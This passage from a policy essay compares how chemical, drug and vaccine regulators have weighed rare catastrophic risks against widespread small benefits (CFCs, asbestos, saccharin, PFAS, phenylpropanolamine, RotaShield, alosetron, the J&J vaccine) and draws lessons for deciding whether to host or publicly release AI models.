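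In the comments, the post's author gives an example where each use adds 2 units of value but has a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that does 100 units of harm and wipes out all the gains. A single use is worth 0.98 units on average. A thousand uses almost certainly lead to disaster, for an average of nearly −100. The average is highest at about 50 uses and becomes negative beyond about 124.

This can happen even if each use doesn't become riskier as the number grows, although one commenter thought otherwise. But the disaster does have to destroy the gains from all the other uses. If each disaster subtracted 100 and left the other gains intact, a thousand uses would be worth 980. The argument therefore applies to a pandemic that kills everyone, but much less to the standard catastrophe, which most users would survive.

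Another comment points out that learning from textbooks usually involves a kind of vetting. Studying biology at a university takes talent and years of effort, and teachers may notice a student who seems dangerous, while someone can learn from a chatbot alone and unobserved. The post's author doubts that educated people are much more moral than others. A further comment mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The cult recruited many students from top universities. People who plan an attack also have a strong reason to get through vetting, so a maker should not assume that vetted users are a hundred times safer.

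### Which products a maker can take back

| Product | What the maker can do after discovering harm | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Stop sales and recall unsold stock | Existing injuries and pills in people's homes |
| AI model on the developer's computers | Switch it off or block certain users | Answers and computer code that users have saved |
| Persistent chemical | Stop sales | Whatever is already in soil, water and people's bodies |
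| Published model weights | Stop distributing them and offer a safer version | Every copy that people have downloaded |

Regulators have withdrawn some drugs and later readmitted them under conditions. A developer can withdraw a hosted AI model faster than a drug maker can recall its pills. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer has much less ability to monitor use or cut anyone off once people have downloaded the model's weights.

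Solaiman and colleagues also point out that publishing a model does not mean everyone can use it. In early 2025, running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines required processors costing at least $200,000. That cost might stop a lone amateur for a while, but people can rent processors, and some smaller models run on an ordinary computer.

A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but it cannot withdraw the weights once they are published. Hosting therefore has option value as long as the developer expects to learn more about the danger. Some developers keep even more control by first releasing a model only to selected users.

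People can also come to depend on a product so much that withdrawing it becomes impractical. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. In a newspaper column, Gans argues that governments should look for ways to make AI adoption easier to reverse. A hospital could do this by making sure its staff can still work without AI.

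Being able to withdraw a product helps little against a sudden catastrophe unless there is some warning. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of AI agents, in which neither reviewing an agent's actions nor being able to undo them can replace preventing irreversible harm. If the standard product had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, full release would be worthwhile only if warning signs let the maker prevent more than half of the catastrophes.

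## How chemical regulators have decided

Governments often have to rely on forecasts when deciding about a persistent chemical, because nobody can remove a gas from the upper atmosphere once it is there. The law determines how far they may consider a chemical's benefits. Some laws require regulators to compare costs with lives saved, while one US food law forbids them to consider benefits at all.

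### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In the mid-1970s, spray cans accounted for more than half of the CFCs used in the United States, according to EPA (1993). Americans bought 2.4 billion aerosol cans of all kinds a year, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission expected the phase-out to affect between a third and a half of them. The affected cans amounted to about four or five per person a year, mostly deodorant, hairspray and household cleaner.

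EPA acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let it restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk" after considering the chemical's benefits and the available substitutes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used its own powers over cosmetics and medicines. The agencies sorted products by purpose and exempted those they considered essential, rather than estimating what all the aerosol cans were worth to their buyers. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists some inhaled medicines, contraceptive foams, aircraft maintenance products and insecticides among the exemptions. Manufacturers had to stop filling other cans with CFCs in December 1978, but shops could sell the stock they already had.

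Adding up the benefits would probably have led to the same decision, because people could easily switch to other products. Hydrocarbon propellants such as butane were flammable but cheaper than CFCs, and deodorant also came in sticks and roll-ons. Buyers therefore lost only the difference in value between a CFC spray and the next best product. If that difference was 10 cents a can, the total loss was about $80 million to $120 million a year.

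The ban cut CFC use in aerosols by about 95 percent, but the uses without cheap substitutes continued. In 1978 EPA expected to decide within a year whether to control CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, but it put off the decision. Refrigeration, foam and electronics manufacturing used more and more CFCs, and by 1985 total US consumption was higher than before the ban. The ban had delayed the problem, but protecting the ozone layer required replacing CFCs in products that people valued much more than aerosol sprays.

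### The essential-use test

In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. They agreed to cut certain CFCs to half of their 1986 level by 1998 (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, 1993). New research kept showing the damage was worse than scientists had thought, and governments soon replaced the cut with a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996.

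When the parties to the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, they allowed exceptions only for essential uses. UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, adopted in 1992, counts a use as essential only if it meets two conditions. The use must be necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", which can include cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, users must take all economically feasible steps to limit how much of the chemical they use and release.

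The number of people who benefit doesn't affect whether a product meets the first condition, unless society as a whole depends on the product. An inhaler for a rare lung disease passes, but a slightly better hairspray fails even if a billion people would use it. This resembles the partial aggregation that Voorhoeve defends, since it excludes small gains before any benefits are added up. The standard product would also fail, because its users could go back to a slightly worse app.

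However, governments wrote the test for chemicals they had already decided to eliminate. They can use it to choose exceptions, but not to decide whether a danger is large enough to justify a ban. If they applied it to everything with a remote chance of causing a disaster, they would ban most consumer products, including many whose risks are negligible.

The second condition can also be hard on people who do need a product. Asthma inhalers were the best-known essential use for years. In 2005 FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* withdrew that status from CFC inhalers of albuterol, a common asthma drug, from the end of 2008. Inhalers with another propellant worked well but were patented and cost more. Anupam Jena and colleagues reported in 2015 that the average amount privately insured patients paid per albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004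 to $25 just after the ban. Use fell slightly. The alternative was feasible for the country as a whole, but it was harder for some patients to afford.

### What the treaty cost and prevented

In 1988 EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol's original targets would cost the United States $21 billion through 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States alone cut its CFCs. A regulator did not have to choose between adding up expected benefits and guarding against the worst case, because both favored the cuts.

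In 2009 the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues modeled a world without the treaty, assuming that production of ozone-destroying chemicals would have grown by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the strength of skin-burning summer sunlight more than doubled at the latitudes of Europe and the United States. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues added the damage to plants, which would have absorbed much less carbon dioxide. They estimated that the carbon dioxide left in the air would have warmed the planet by a further 0.5 to 1 degree Celsius by the end of the century.

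These simulations probably overstate what the treaty prevented, because they assume that nobody would have cut production as the ozone layer thinned. Governments or companies would surely have reacted at some point. But CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so a late reaction would still have left severe damage.

Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well.

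### The asbestos ban that failed

Asbestos is a mineral fiber that resists heat and corrosion, and breathing its dust causes lung cancer and other diseases. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban almost all products that contained it. Manufacturers sued, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

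The law at that time required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. EPA had compared a complete ban with no further regulation, but it had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save. The judges held that EPA had to start with the mildest option and show that every option short of a ban was inadequate.

They also objected to the cost. The table gives EPA's estimates for four products and for the whole ban. The last cost per life is EPA's estimate of the total cost divided by its estimate of the total lives saved.

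| Banned product | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |
| Everything EPA banned | $450–800 million | 148 or 202 | About $2–5 million |

Only the lower total discounts future lives saved. The four products account for about seven of the lives saved but a large share of the cost. The remaining products account for roughly 195 lives, at a cost of $1 million to $2 million each. EPA had a good case for regulating the products that accounted for most of the benefit and a very bad one for regulating shingles, and it would have done better to separate them.

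Critics often cite a much higher figure for the whole ban. Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) reports that the ban cost $49 million per life saved, about ten times the extra wages workers demanded per statistical death. But $49 million seems to be the most EPA was willing to spend to save a life, rather than the average. Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* explains that economists looked for the cost per life above which EPA became reluctant to regulate.

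A ban on the standard product would look expensive by this measure. It would cost users $5 billion a year and save 100 lives on average, or $50 million per life. That is about $19 million in 1989 prices, which is less than for pipe or shingles but nearly four times the $5 million from wage studies. If a rival product supplied 95 percent of the benefit, however, users would lose only $250 million a year, and the ban would cost $2.5 million per life. A good substitute can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis even when the danger stays the same.

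### Uncounted lives and dangerous substitutes

EPA had counted only the lives that its asbestos ban would save in the first thirteen years, although asbestos diseases usually take decades to develop. It treated lives saved later as an "unquantified" benefit, and used that benefit to defend the cost of banning asbestos pipe. The judges accepted that benefits nobody can measure may decide a close case, but they rejected EPA's approach of stopping the count early and then relying on the benefits it had left out.

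The court also told EPA to discount lives based on when people fall ill instead of when they breathe the dust. At 3 percent a year, a death prevented thirty years after exposure would then count as about 0.4 of a death prevented today. So the court wanted EPA to count more years but give less weight to the lives saved in them. Counting more years could have made the ban look better or worse, depending on how many people would have fallen ill after 2000.

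Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths EPA expected to prevent, at a comparatively low cost. The judges wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold this part of the ban if only those estimates had been in dispute. But a study EPA had commissioned raised doubts about putting asbestos-free brakes on cars designed for asbestos ones, and EPA had not estimated how many people might die in crashes caused by the change. EPA had also not properly examined the cancer risks of substitute materials, and the court gave deaths caused by substitutes the same weight as deaths caused by asbestos.

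That principle is sound, but the court's comparison for pipes was misleading. It noted that plants making PVC, a plastic that would replace some asbestos pipe, might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year, far more than the pipe ban would prevent. That estimate covered all PVC plants, and the pipe ban would have caused only some of those deaths. EPA also thought strict controls could reduce the 20 deaths to one.

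According to Rothschild (2024), for several decades after the ruling EPA did not use the law to ban any other chemical already on the market. Some of its staff blamed the requirement to weigh costs and benefits. Asbestos largely disappeared from new products anyway, mostly because of lawsuits, insurance costs and public fear. US consumption fell from about 800,000 tons in 1973 to a few hundred tons a year by the early 2020s.

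### Judging the risk without the cost

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. EPA must now decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and if it does, remove that risk. EPA can consider costs when choosing restrictions and deciding how quickly they take effect. It may also exempt a critical use that has no feasible safer alternative. This exemption closely resembles the essential-use test.

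This change could affect a product like the one in the standard example, if it were a chemical. EPA often compares a person's lifetime cancer risk with benchmarks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. A yearly risk of 1 in a million adds up to about 1 in 12,500 over 80 years, which EPA might well find unreasonable. EPA would then consider the $5 billion benefit only when choosing a remedy.

In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that US companies still imported. The ban covers replacement brakes, many gaskets, and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. EPA estimated that the ban's measurable costs were higher than its measurable health benefits, partly because few workers still handled the material. This shortfall would have been a serious obstacle to the ban under the 1991 ruling.

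Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025) links chrysotile to more than 40,000 cancer deaths a year. That figure is a poor guide to how many deaths the ban can prevent, because most people now dying from asbestos inhaled it decades ago or from materials in old buildings.

The strongest objection from industry concerned chlorine, which cities use to make drinking water safe. Olin, a chlorine producer, warned EPA in 2022 that a ban on asbestos would further tighten an already tight supply. Producers can make chlorine without asbestos, so the question was how long they needed to convert their plants. EPA gave them at least five years, and up to twelve for a company with several plants to convert.

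The ban then survived a change of government. In 2025 EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped the plan in July. Borst's *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (2026) reports that the agency was defending the ban against both industry and health groups. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). It found that none of the challengers had properly shown a right to sue, so it did not decide whether the ban was lawful.

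Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, describes how the two sides failed to establish standing for different reasons. The industry associations had not shown in time which companies were their members. Firefighters submitted evidence in time, including data that they develop mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, at twice the usual rate, but the court considered their claim about future harm too speculative. A trade association can submit better documents next time, but people who each face a small extra chance of disease have a much harder problem, because the smallness of each person's risk keeps them out of court.

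The same court had struck down a similar rule in September. EPA had banned 40 of 53 uses of methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, and set strict limits on the others. Steven Jones (2026) explains in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that the judges required EPA to show an unreasonable risk for each use separately. They also rejected the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Bergeson (2026) stresses in *The East Fork Decision* that EPA must support such rules with substantial evidence, a stricter standard than most agencies face.

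The 2016 law therefore removed cost from the first step but did not make bans easy to defend. If a product has fifty uses, EPA may need evidence about the risk of each one. The asbestos ban remains in force, and the 60-day deadline for new court challenges passed in 2024, but nobody knows whether the ban would have survived a ruling on its merits.

### Additives that cause cancer in animals

The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, forbids the FDA from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a similar clause for colorings in 1960. Neither clause has an exception for a small risk or a large benefit.

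The rule was defensible because scientists in the 1950s could not say that any dose of a carcinogen was safe, and companies had a strong interest in persuading officials that their products were harmless. A new additive also has no users who would miss it. But laboratories later learned to detect far smaller risks, and the rule did not allow officials to ignore them.

In 1986, the FDA tried to allow two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in animals, because it judged the risk to people to be tiny. It put the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19 and 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. At a risk of 1 in 19 billion, the chance of even one case of cancer among all Americans then alive was little more than 1 percent. A federal appeals court nevertheless ruled in 1987 that the Delaney Clause, which bans color additives found to cause cancer in people or animals,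 allowed no exceptions, however trivial the risk.

Saccharin was a much harder case politically. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumors in rats whose diet was 5 percent saccharin, and FDA proposed to ban the sweetener from food. Newspapers pointed out that a person would have to drink around 800 cans of diet soda a day to get as much. FDA had already banned cyclamate, the main rival, so Americans had no other approved calorie-free sweetener. Dieters and people with diabetes protested in large numbers.

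FDA estimated that if everyone in the country drank one diet soda a day, saccharin would cause between zero and 1,200 extra cases of bladder cancer a year. If every case were fatal and each death counted as a $10 million loss, the highest estimate would mean a loss of $12 billion a year, or about $56 for each of the 216 million Americans. Weighing the benefits against this risk could have led to either a ban or approval, depending on the true number of cases and how much people valued sweet drinks without sugar, but the Delaney Clause did not allow FDA to consider either factor.

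As a compromise, FDA suggested that shops could still sell saccharin as a nonprescription drug if manufacturers showed that it had a medical benefit. This would have preserved access for people with diabetes but not for ordinary dieters. Congress instead suspended the proposed ban for 18 months in November 1977 and required a warning label. It kept renewing the suspension, and FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. Researchers eventually concluded that the tumors came from a process in rats that does not happen in people, and Congress removed the label requirement in 2000.

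The outcome was good, but legislators in 1977 could not have known that. They were responding to millions of voters who used saccharin every day and had nothing to replace it with. Unlike people who miss out on a new product, these voters knew what they were about to lose.

Red No. 3, a dye in candy and maraschino cherries, had no such defenders. In 1990 FDA banned it from cosmetics because high doses caused thyroid tumors in male rats, but still allowed it in food and in medicines that people swallow. Consumer groups petitioned FDA in 2022 to apply the Delaney Clause to those uses too. FDA did so in January 2025, although it said the dye causes tumors in rats through a hormonal process that does not occur in people, and that people typically consume much less of it than the rats were given. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug companies have until January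 2028.

Red No. 3 was a strange priority judged by expected deaths, but consumers lost very little from the ban because candy makers could use other colorings and nobody had a medical need for a particular shade of red. A rigid rule causes little trouble when people can easily replace the product it forbids. Saccharin's supporters defeated the same rule because they did not yet have a replacement for saccharin.

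In 1992 a court ruled that the clause applied strictly to pesticide residues in processed food. Congress then also dropped the clause for pesticides, replacing it in 1996 with a standard of "reasonable certainty" that the residues would cause no harm.

### PFAS in Europe

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that resist heat, water and grease. Companies use them in raincoats, frying pans and medical devices, and to make computer chips. Researchers have linked some PFAS to cancer and weaker immune responses, but have studied most of them far less. PFAS or the substances they turn into can last in the environment for centuries.

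In 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting almost all PFAS across the European Union. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* puts the number of chemicals at around 14,000. Regulators had earlier restricted a few of the best-known ones, and manufacturers often switched to close relatives with similar problems. Restricting the whole group prevents such switches, but it also covers chemicals that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

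European law lets regulators restrict a chemical if it poses an unacceptable risk, and requires them to consider the economic effects and the available alternatives. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) divides this work between two committees. Its risk committee finished in March 2026 and found the existing rules on PFAS insufficient. CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026) notes that the committee treats PFAS as having no safe threshold, so any release is potentially harmful.

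Taken alone, that finding would support banning every use. A second committee asks whether a restriction is worth its cost. Nobody can put a reliable money value on the damage from thousands of barely studied chemicals, so officials used the tons released as a stand-in for harm. They could then compare uses by the cost of preventing each ton, although a ton of one PFAS may be far more dangerous than a ton of another.

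The committee supports exemptions for particular uses where an immediate ban would bring "more negative than positive impacts" (SpecialChem, *ECHA supports EU-wide restriction on PFAS*, 2026). The risk committee wants companies with exemptions to limit and report their emissions and to label consumer products. The proposal also leaves out the active ingredients of medicines and pesticides, which other laws cover.

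Under the original proposal, makers of most consumer products, such as clothing, cosmetics, ski wax and household frying pans, would have 18 months to stop using PFAS, because acceptable alternatives already exist. Where PFAS are harder to replace, their use could continue for a further five or twelve years. The longer periods were meant for products such as implanted medical devices, where a poor replacement could injure patients. Time limits like these maintain pressure to find substitutes while avoiding the immediate harm of a ban.

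Since August 2026, a separate packaging law has restricted PFAS in packaging that touches food (Houba, 2026, *EU packaging regulation enters into force*). The benefit of PFAS in a burger wrapper is very small, because paper makers can keep grease off a customer's hands in other ways.

The broader PFAS restriction has moved slowly. On November 18, 2026, EU auditors criticized the bloc for failing to curb the chemicals, according to Euronews' *EU has failed to curb harmful 'forever chemicals', auditors warn* (2026). The next day, the second committee adopted its final opinion, ending a formal evaluation that took almost five and a half years, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. During that time, companies kept selling products whose PFAS will remain in the environment for generations. Both committees now support a restriction with justified exceptions.

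The committees only advise. The European Commission has to draft the law, expected in early 2027 according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026), and national governments then vote on it. The list of exemptions could still change, as a French bill did in 2024. The bill would have banned PFAS in several consumer products, including cookware. After workers at the company that makes Tefal pans protested in Paris, legislators removed cookware but kept clothing, cosmetics and ski wax. The exemption went to a few thousand people who feared for their jobs, rather than to the millions of cooks who would each have lost a little convenience.

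## How drug and vaccine regulators have decided

Some chemical laws forbid officials from considering a product's benefits, but drug regulators have to consider them because every drug can harm somebody. In the United States, a company must show the FDA that a new drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA mostly compares health benefits with health risks, so it rarely needs to put a dollar value on a life when it approves a drug.

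### The benefit-risk framework

In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, urged FDA to weigh benefits and risks more systematically. *Applied behavioral and decision sciences* describes how FDA responded by building a structured framework with help from decision scientists. A 2012 law then required FDA to use one, without changing the standard for approval. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out the current version. Reviewers work through four subjects:

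- the condition, including how serious it is and whom it affects,
- the treatments people already have,
- the benefit of the new drug,
- its risks, and whether warnings or restrictions could reduce them.

For each subject, FDA reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. The FDA accepts more risk and more uncertainty when a disease is serious and has no good treatment. It accepts less when the disease is mild, when safer treatments exist, or when healthy people will take the product. The standard product would do badly on all four subjects because its users are not ill, they could go back to a slightly worse app, they gain little, and a warning label would not prevent the catastrophe.

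FDA calls the final weighing of benefits and risks a "qualitative, subjective judgment". For example, a trial might show that a drug prevents heart attacks but causes bleeding, and the patients in the trial might be healthier than those who will later take the drug. FDA has to decide how bad each outcome is and how far to trust the trial. Companies can submit calculations that combine benefits and harms into one figure, but FDA treats these as one input among several. The written framework lets outsiders read FDA's reasons, but they can't tell exactly how much weight each reason had or whether FDA treated two similar drugs alike.

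The FDA also decides for patients as a group. It may refuse a drug that some of them would take, if the drug would do more harm than good overall and doctors could not tell in advance who would benefit.

European practice is similar. According to *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19*, the European Medicines Agency began a project in 2009 and settled on a qualitative assessment for most drugs, suggesting *multi-criteria decision analysis* for close cases. In that method, officials score a drug on each effect, weight the scores by each effect's importance, and add them up. The agency does not require the method, partly because of doubts about how to interpret the results. According to *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, the FDA has also tried it, first for a new use of the heart drug ticagrelor.

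### A cold remedy that caused strokes

Phenylpropanolamine, an ingredient in cold remedies and diet pills, is probably the closest real case to the standard example. Americans bought billions of doses for minor benefits, and the FDA estimated that the drug caused close to 100 deaths a year.

Doctors had reported hemorrhagic strokes (bleeding in or around the brain) in young women who had recently taken the diet pills. But some young women have strokes without taking the drug, so these reports could not show that it was responsible. The FDA and the manufacturers agreed on a study, and the companies chose researchers at Yale to run it.

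Kernan, Viscoli and colleagues (2000), in *Phenylpropanolamine and the risk of hemorrhagic stroke*, compared 702 stroke patients aged 18 to 49 with 1,376 similar people who had not had a stroke. They asked everyone which medicines they had taken in the days before the stroke, or before a matching date. Six women with strokes had taken diet pills containing phenylpropanolamine in the previous three days, compared with one woman in a comparison group about twice as large. After adjusting for smoking, high blood pressure and other differences, they estimated that the pills multiplied a woman's odds of a stroke by about 16. Because only seven women had taken the pills, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 182. For cold remedies containing the drug, the odds were about 23 percent higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

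FDA's *Phenylpropanolamine-Containing Drug Products for Over-the-Counter Human Use; Tentative Final Monographs* (2005) estimates that the drug caused 200 to 500 strokes a year in this age group, about a quarter of them fatal. That range is probably too narrow. Mersfelder's *Phenylpropanolamine and stroke* reports that the researchers put a woman's risk from the diet pills between 1 in 107,000 and 1 in 3.3 million, a thirtyfold range.

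In October 2000, 13 of FDA's 14 advisers agreed that phenylpropanolamine, a drug used in cold remedies and diet pills, was linked to strokes. The next month, FDA asked companies to stop selling it. In *Safety of Phenylpropanolamine* (2000), FDA called the risk "very low" but gave three reasons for removal: strokes do irreversible damage, nobody could predict who would have one, and the drug treated only minor conditions. Other decongestants were also available. In *Phenylpropanolamine and hemorrhagic stroke*, Fleming (2001) called the request excessive, particularly for cold remedies that people had used safely for years. The evidence against those remedies was much weaker than the evidence against the diet pills.

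FDA later valued the lives saved by the removal at $250 million to $625 million a year, based on preventing 50 to 125 deaths a year at $5 million per life. Reformulating and relabeling about 100 products had a one-time cost of $11 million to $51 million, plus recall costs that FDA could not estimate.

FDA assigned no value to what users lost. Diet pill sales were only $48 million a year. If the pills caused most of the strokes, buyers would have had to value them at about six times their price for the benefit to outweigh even the lower estimate of the harm. Removing the cold remedies is harder to judge, because some people with colds lost more than FDA had assumed. FDA expected manufacturers to switch to pseudoephedrine or phenylephrine. But a 2006 law moved pseudoephedrine behind the pharmacy counter because people were making methamphetamine from it. In 2023, FDA's advisers voted unanimously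 that phenylephrine taken by mouth does not relieve congestion.

Most companies stopped selling phenylpropanolamine soon after FDA asked them to, partly to avoid lawsuits. FDA formally withdrew approval more than thirteen years later, in *Phenylpropanolamine; Withdrawal of Approval of 13 New Drug Applications* (2014).

### RotaShield and the children of poor countries

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in infants, and the FDA approved the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, in August 1998. A few infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The cases were too few to show that the vaccine was responsible, so officials mentioned the problem on the label and watched for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. Within a year they had received 15 reports of intussusception and suspended vaccination.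 The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* gives the estimated risk as 1 extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000.

*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* puts US deaths from rotavirus at 20 to 60 a year and considers the withdrawal prudent there. Worldwide, rotavirus killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. The table uses the lower figure and assumes 4 million births a year in the United States and 130 million in the world. It also assumes that 1 percent of bowel obstructions would be fatal in the United States and all of them elsewhere.

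| Per 100,000 infants | United States | World average |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without a vaccine | 0.5 to 1.5 | About 270 |
| Extra bowel obstructions from RotaShield | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths from those obstructions | 0.1 | 10 |

Even under this very pessimistic assumption, RotaShield would have saved lives on balance worldwide if it had prevented more than 4 percent of rotavirus deaths. In US trials it prevented around 80 percent of severe cases. It would probably have prevented more deaths than it caused in the United States too, although the numbers there were small. American officials also had to consider whether parents would trust other vaccines after one had injured healthy babies.

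*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* argues that the failure to test and use RotaShield in poor countries may have led to millions of deaths. That estimate is probably too high. Rotavirus killed roughly 3.5 to 6 million people over ten years, so to save millions, the vaccine would have had to reach most infants quickly and prevent about half of the deaths. New vaccines usually take years to reach poor countries, and later rotavirus vaccines have worked less well there than in rich ones. But preventing even a tenth of the deaths would have saved several hundred thousand lives.

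The FDA had no authority over other countries, but their health ministers would have struggled to explain why local children should get a vaccine that Americans considered too dangerous. American officials were deciding for a country where few children died of rotavirus, and their decision made the vaccine much harder to use in the countries where it could have saved the most lives.

Two replacement vaccines each went through a trial of more than 60,000 infants. About half the infants in each trial received the vaccine, which by the 3/n rule is just enough to exclude a risk as high as RotaShield's. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that later studies in some countries found 1 or 2 extra cases per 100,000 infants. Health authorities kept recommending both vaccines. The large trials made the replacements safer choices, but the United States went without a rotavirus vaccine until 2006.

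### Alosetron's return

Irritable bowel syndrome causes pain and diarrhea and is rarely dangerous, but severe cases can make it hard to leave the house. In February 2000 FDA approved alosetron for women with the disorder. According to FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*, by November the agency knew of 49 cases of ischemic colitis (bowel damage from poor blood flow) and 21 cases of serious complications of constipation, and some of these patients had died.

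The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew Lotronex that month. Many patients blamed the FDA, but Woodcock (2000) explained in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* that the agency had offered to let the company keep selling the drug under restrictions. California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market* reports that thousands of patients protested, many saying nothing else had helped.

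FDA (2002) let the drug return that June, but only for women with severe symptoms who had not responded to other treatments. Fewer than 5 percent of cases of the disorder are severe. Doctors had to enroll in a special program before prescribing the drug. It was the first drug FDA had allowed back after a withdrawal for safety reasons.

People still disagreed about the danger. Public Citizen, a consumer group, contrasted the FDA's estimate that 1 in 182 patients would develop ischemic colitis within 24 weeks with the company's figure of 1 in 700. Moynihan (2002) reported in *Alosetron* that senior FDA advisers expected more deaths. The FDA has since found no increase in severe outcomes and dropped the special program in 2023, as *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies* notes. The number of cases is low partly because few women take the drug.

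The restriction directed the drug to the women with the most to gain. In *Using the Incremental Net Benefit Framework for Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis*, Lynd, Najafzadeh and colleagues combined data on alosetron's effects with patients' views of how bad each symptom and side effect was. They measured the net benefit in years of life, adjusted for how patients valued their health. For every 1,000 women treated, the net gain was about 36 such years if their symptoms were severe, 30 if moderate and 18 if mild. For mild symptoms, the range of uncertainty included a small net harm.

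### How much risk patients accept

The estimates of what patients valued came from *Quantifying Women's Stated Benefit–Risk Trade-Off Preferences for IBS Treatment Outcomes*, by Johnson, Hauber and colleagues. The researchers asked 589 American women with irritable bowel syndrome to make eight choices each between pairs of imaginary medicines. For example, one medicine might leave four weeks of pain a month but have no serious side effects, while the other would cut the pain to two weeks but give 1 in 100 users a perforated bowel.

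The researchers used these choices to calculate how much each improvement and each risk mattered to the women. The *maximum acceptable risk* is the level of risk at which the added danger cancels out the relief. For the largest improvement in symptoms, the women would accept a 1.34 percent risk of a perforated bowel, which requires surgery, or a 2.65 percent risk of a severe blockage. Women with more serious symptoms accepted more risk. For meaningful improvements, all of the risks the women would accept were well above alosetron's actual rates.

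Johnson and various colleagues also surveyed people with Crohn's disease (2007) and multiple sclerosis (2009) about risks of death. In exchange for a large improvement, patients typically accepted a yearly risk of death or severe disability somewhat below 1 percent. If a death is valued at $10 million, a 0.5 percent yearly risk of death is equivalent to losing $50,000 a year. A gain of $50 would justify a risk of only 1 in 200,000, a thousand times smaller.

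The exact percentages may be unreliable. Johnson and colleagues never showed the women a risk above 1 percent, so their two highest figures are extrapolations. The choices were hypothetical, and the company that sold alosetron funded the study. People may also not treat a 1 percent risk as ten times worse than a 0.1 percent risk. In *Eliciting Benefit–Risk Preferences and Probability-Weighted Utility Using Choice-Format Conjoint Analysis* (2011), Van Houtven, Johnson and colleagues developed a way to test for this and examined how it affects the results. An average can also hide large differences between people, but this matters less for a prescription drug because a cautious patient can decline it.

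### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On April 13, 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. More than 6.8 million people had received it, and six women aged 18 to 48 had developed dangerous clots in the brain together with a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Ten days later, officials had confirmed 15 such cases, all in women, three of whom had died.

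Advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared the benefits and risks by age and sex. The table shows their estimates per million doses given to women.

| Women aged | Clotting cases caused | Hospital admissions prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 49 | 7 | 297 | 6 |
| 50 or older | 1 | 2,454 | 394 |

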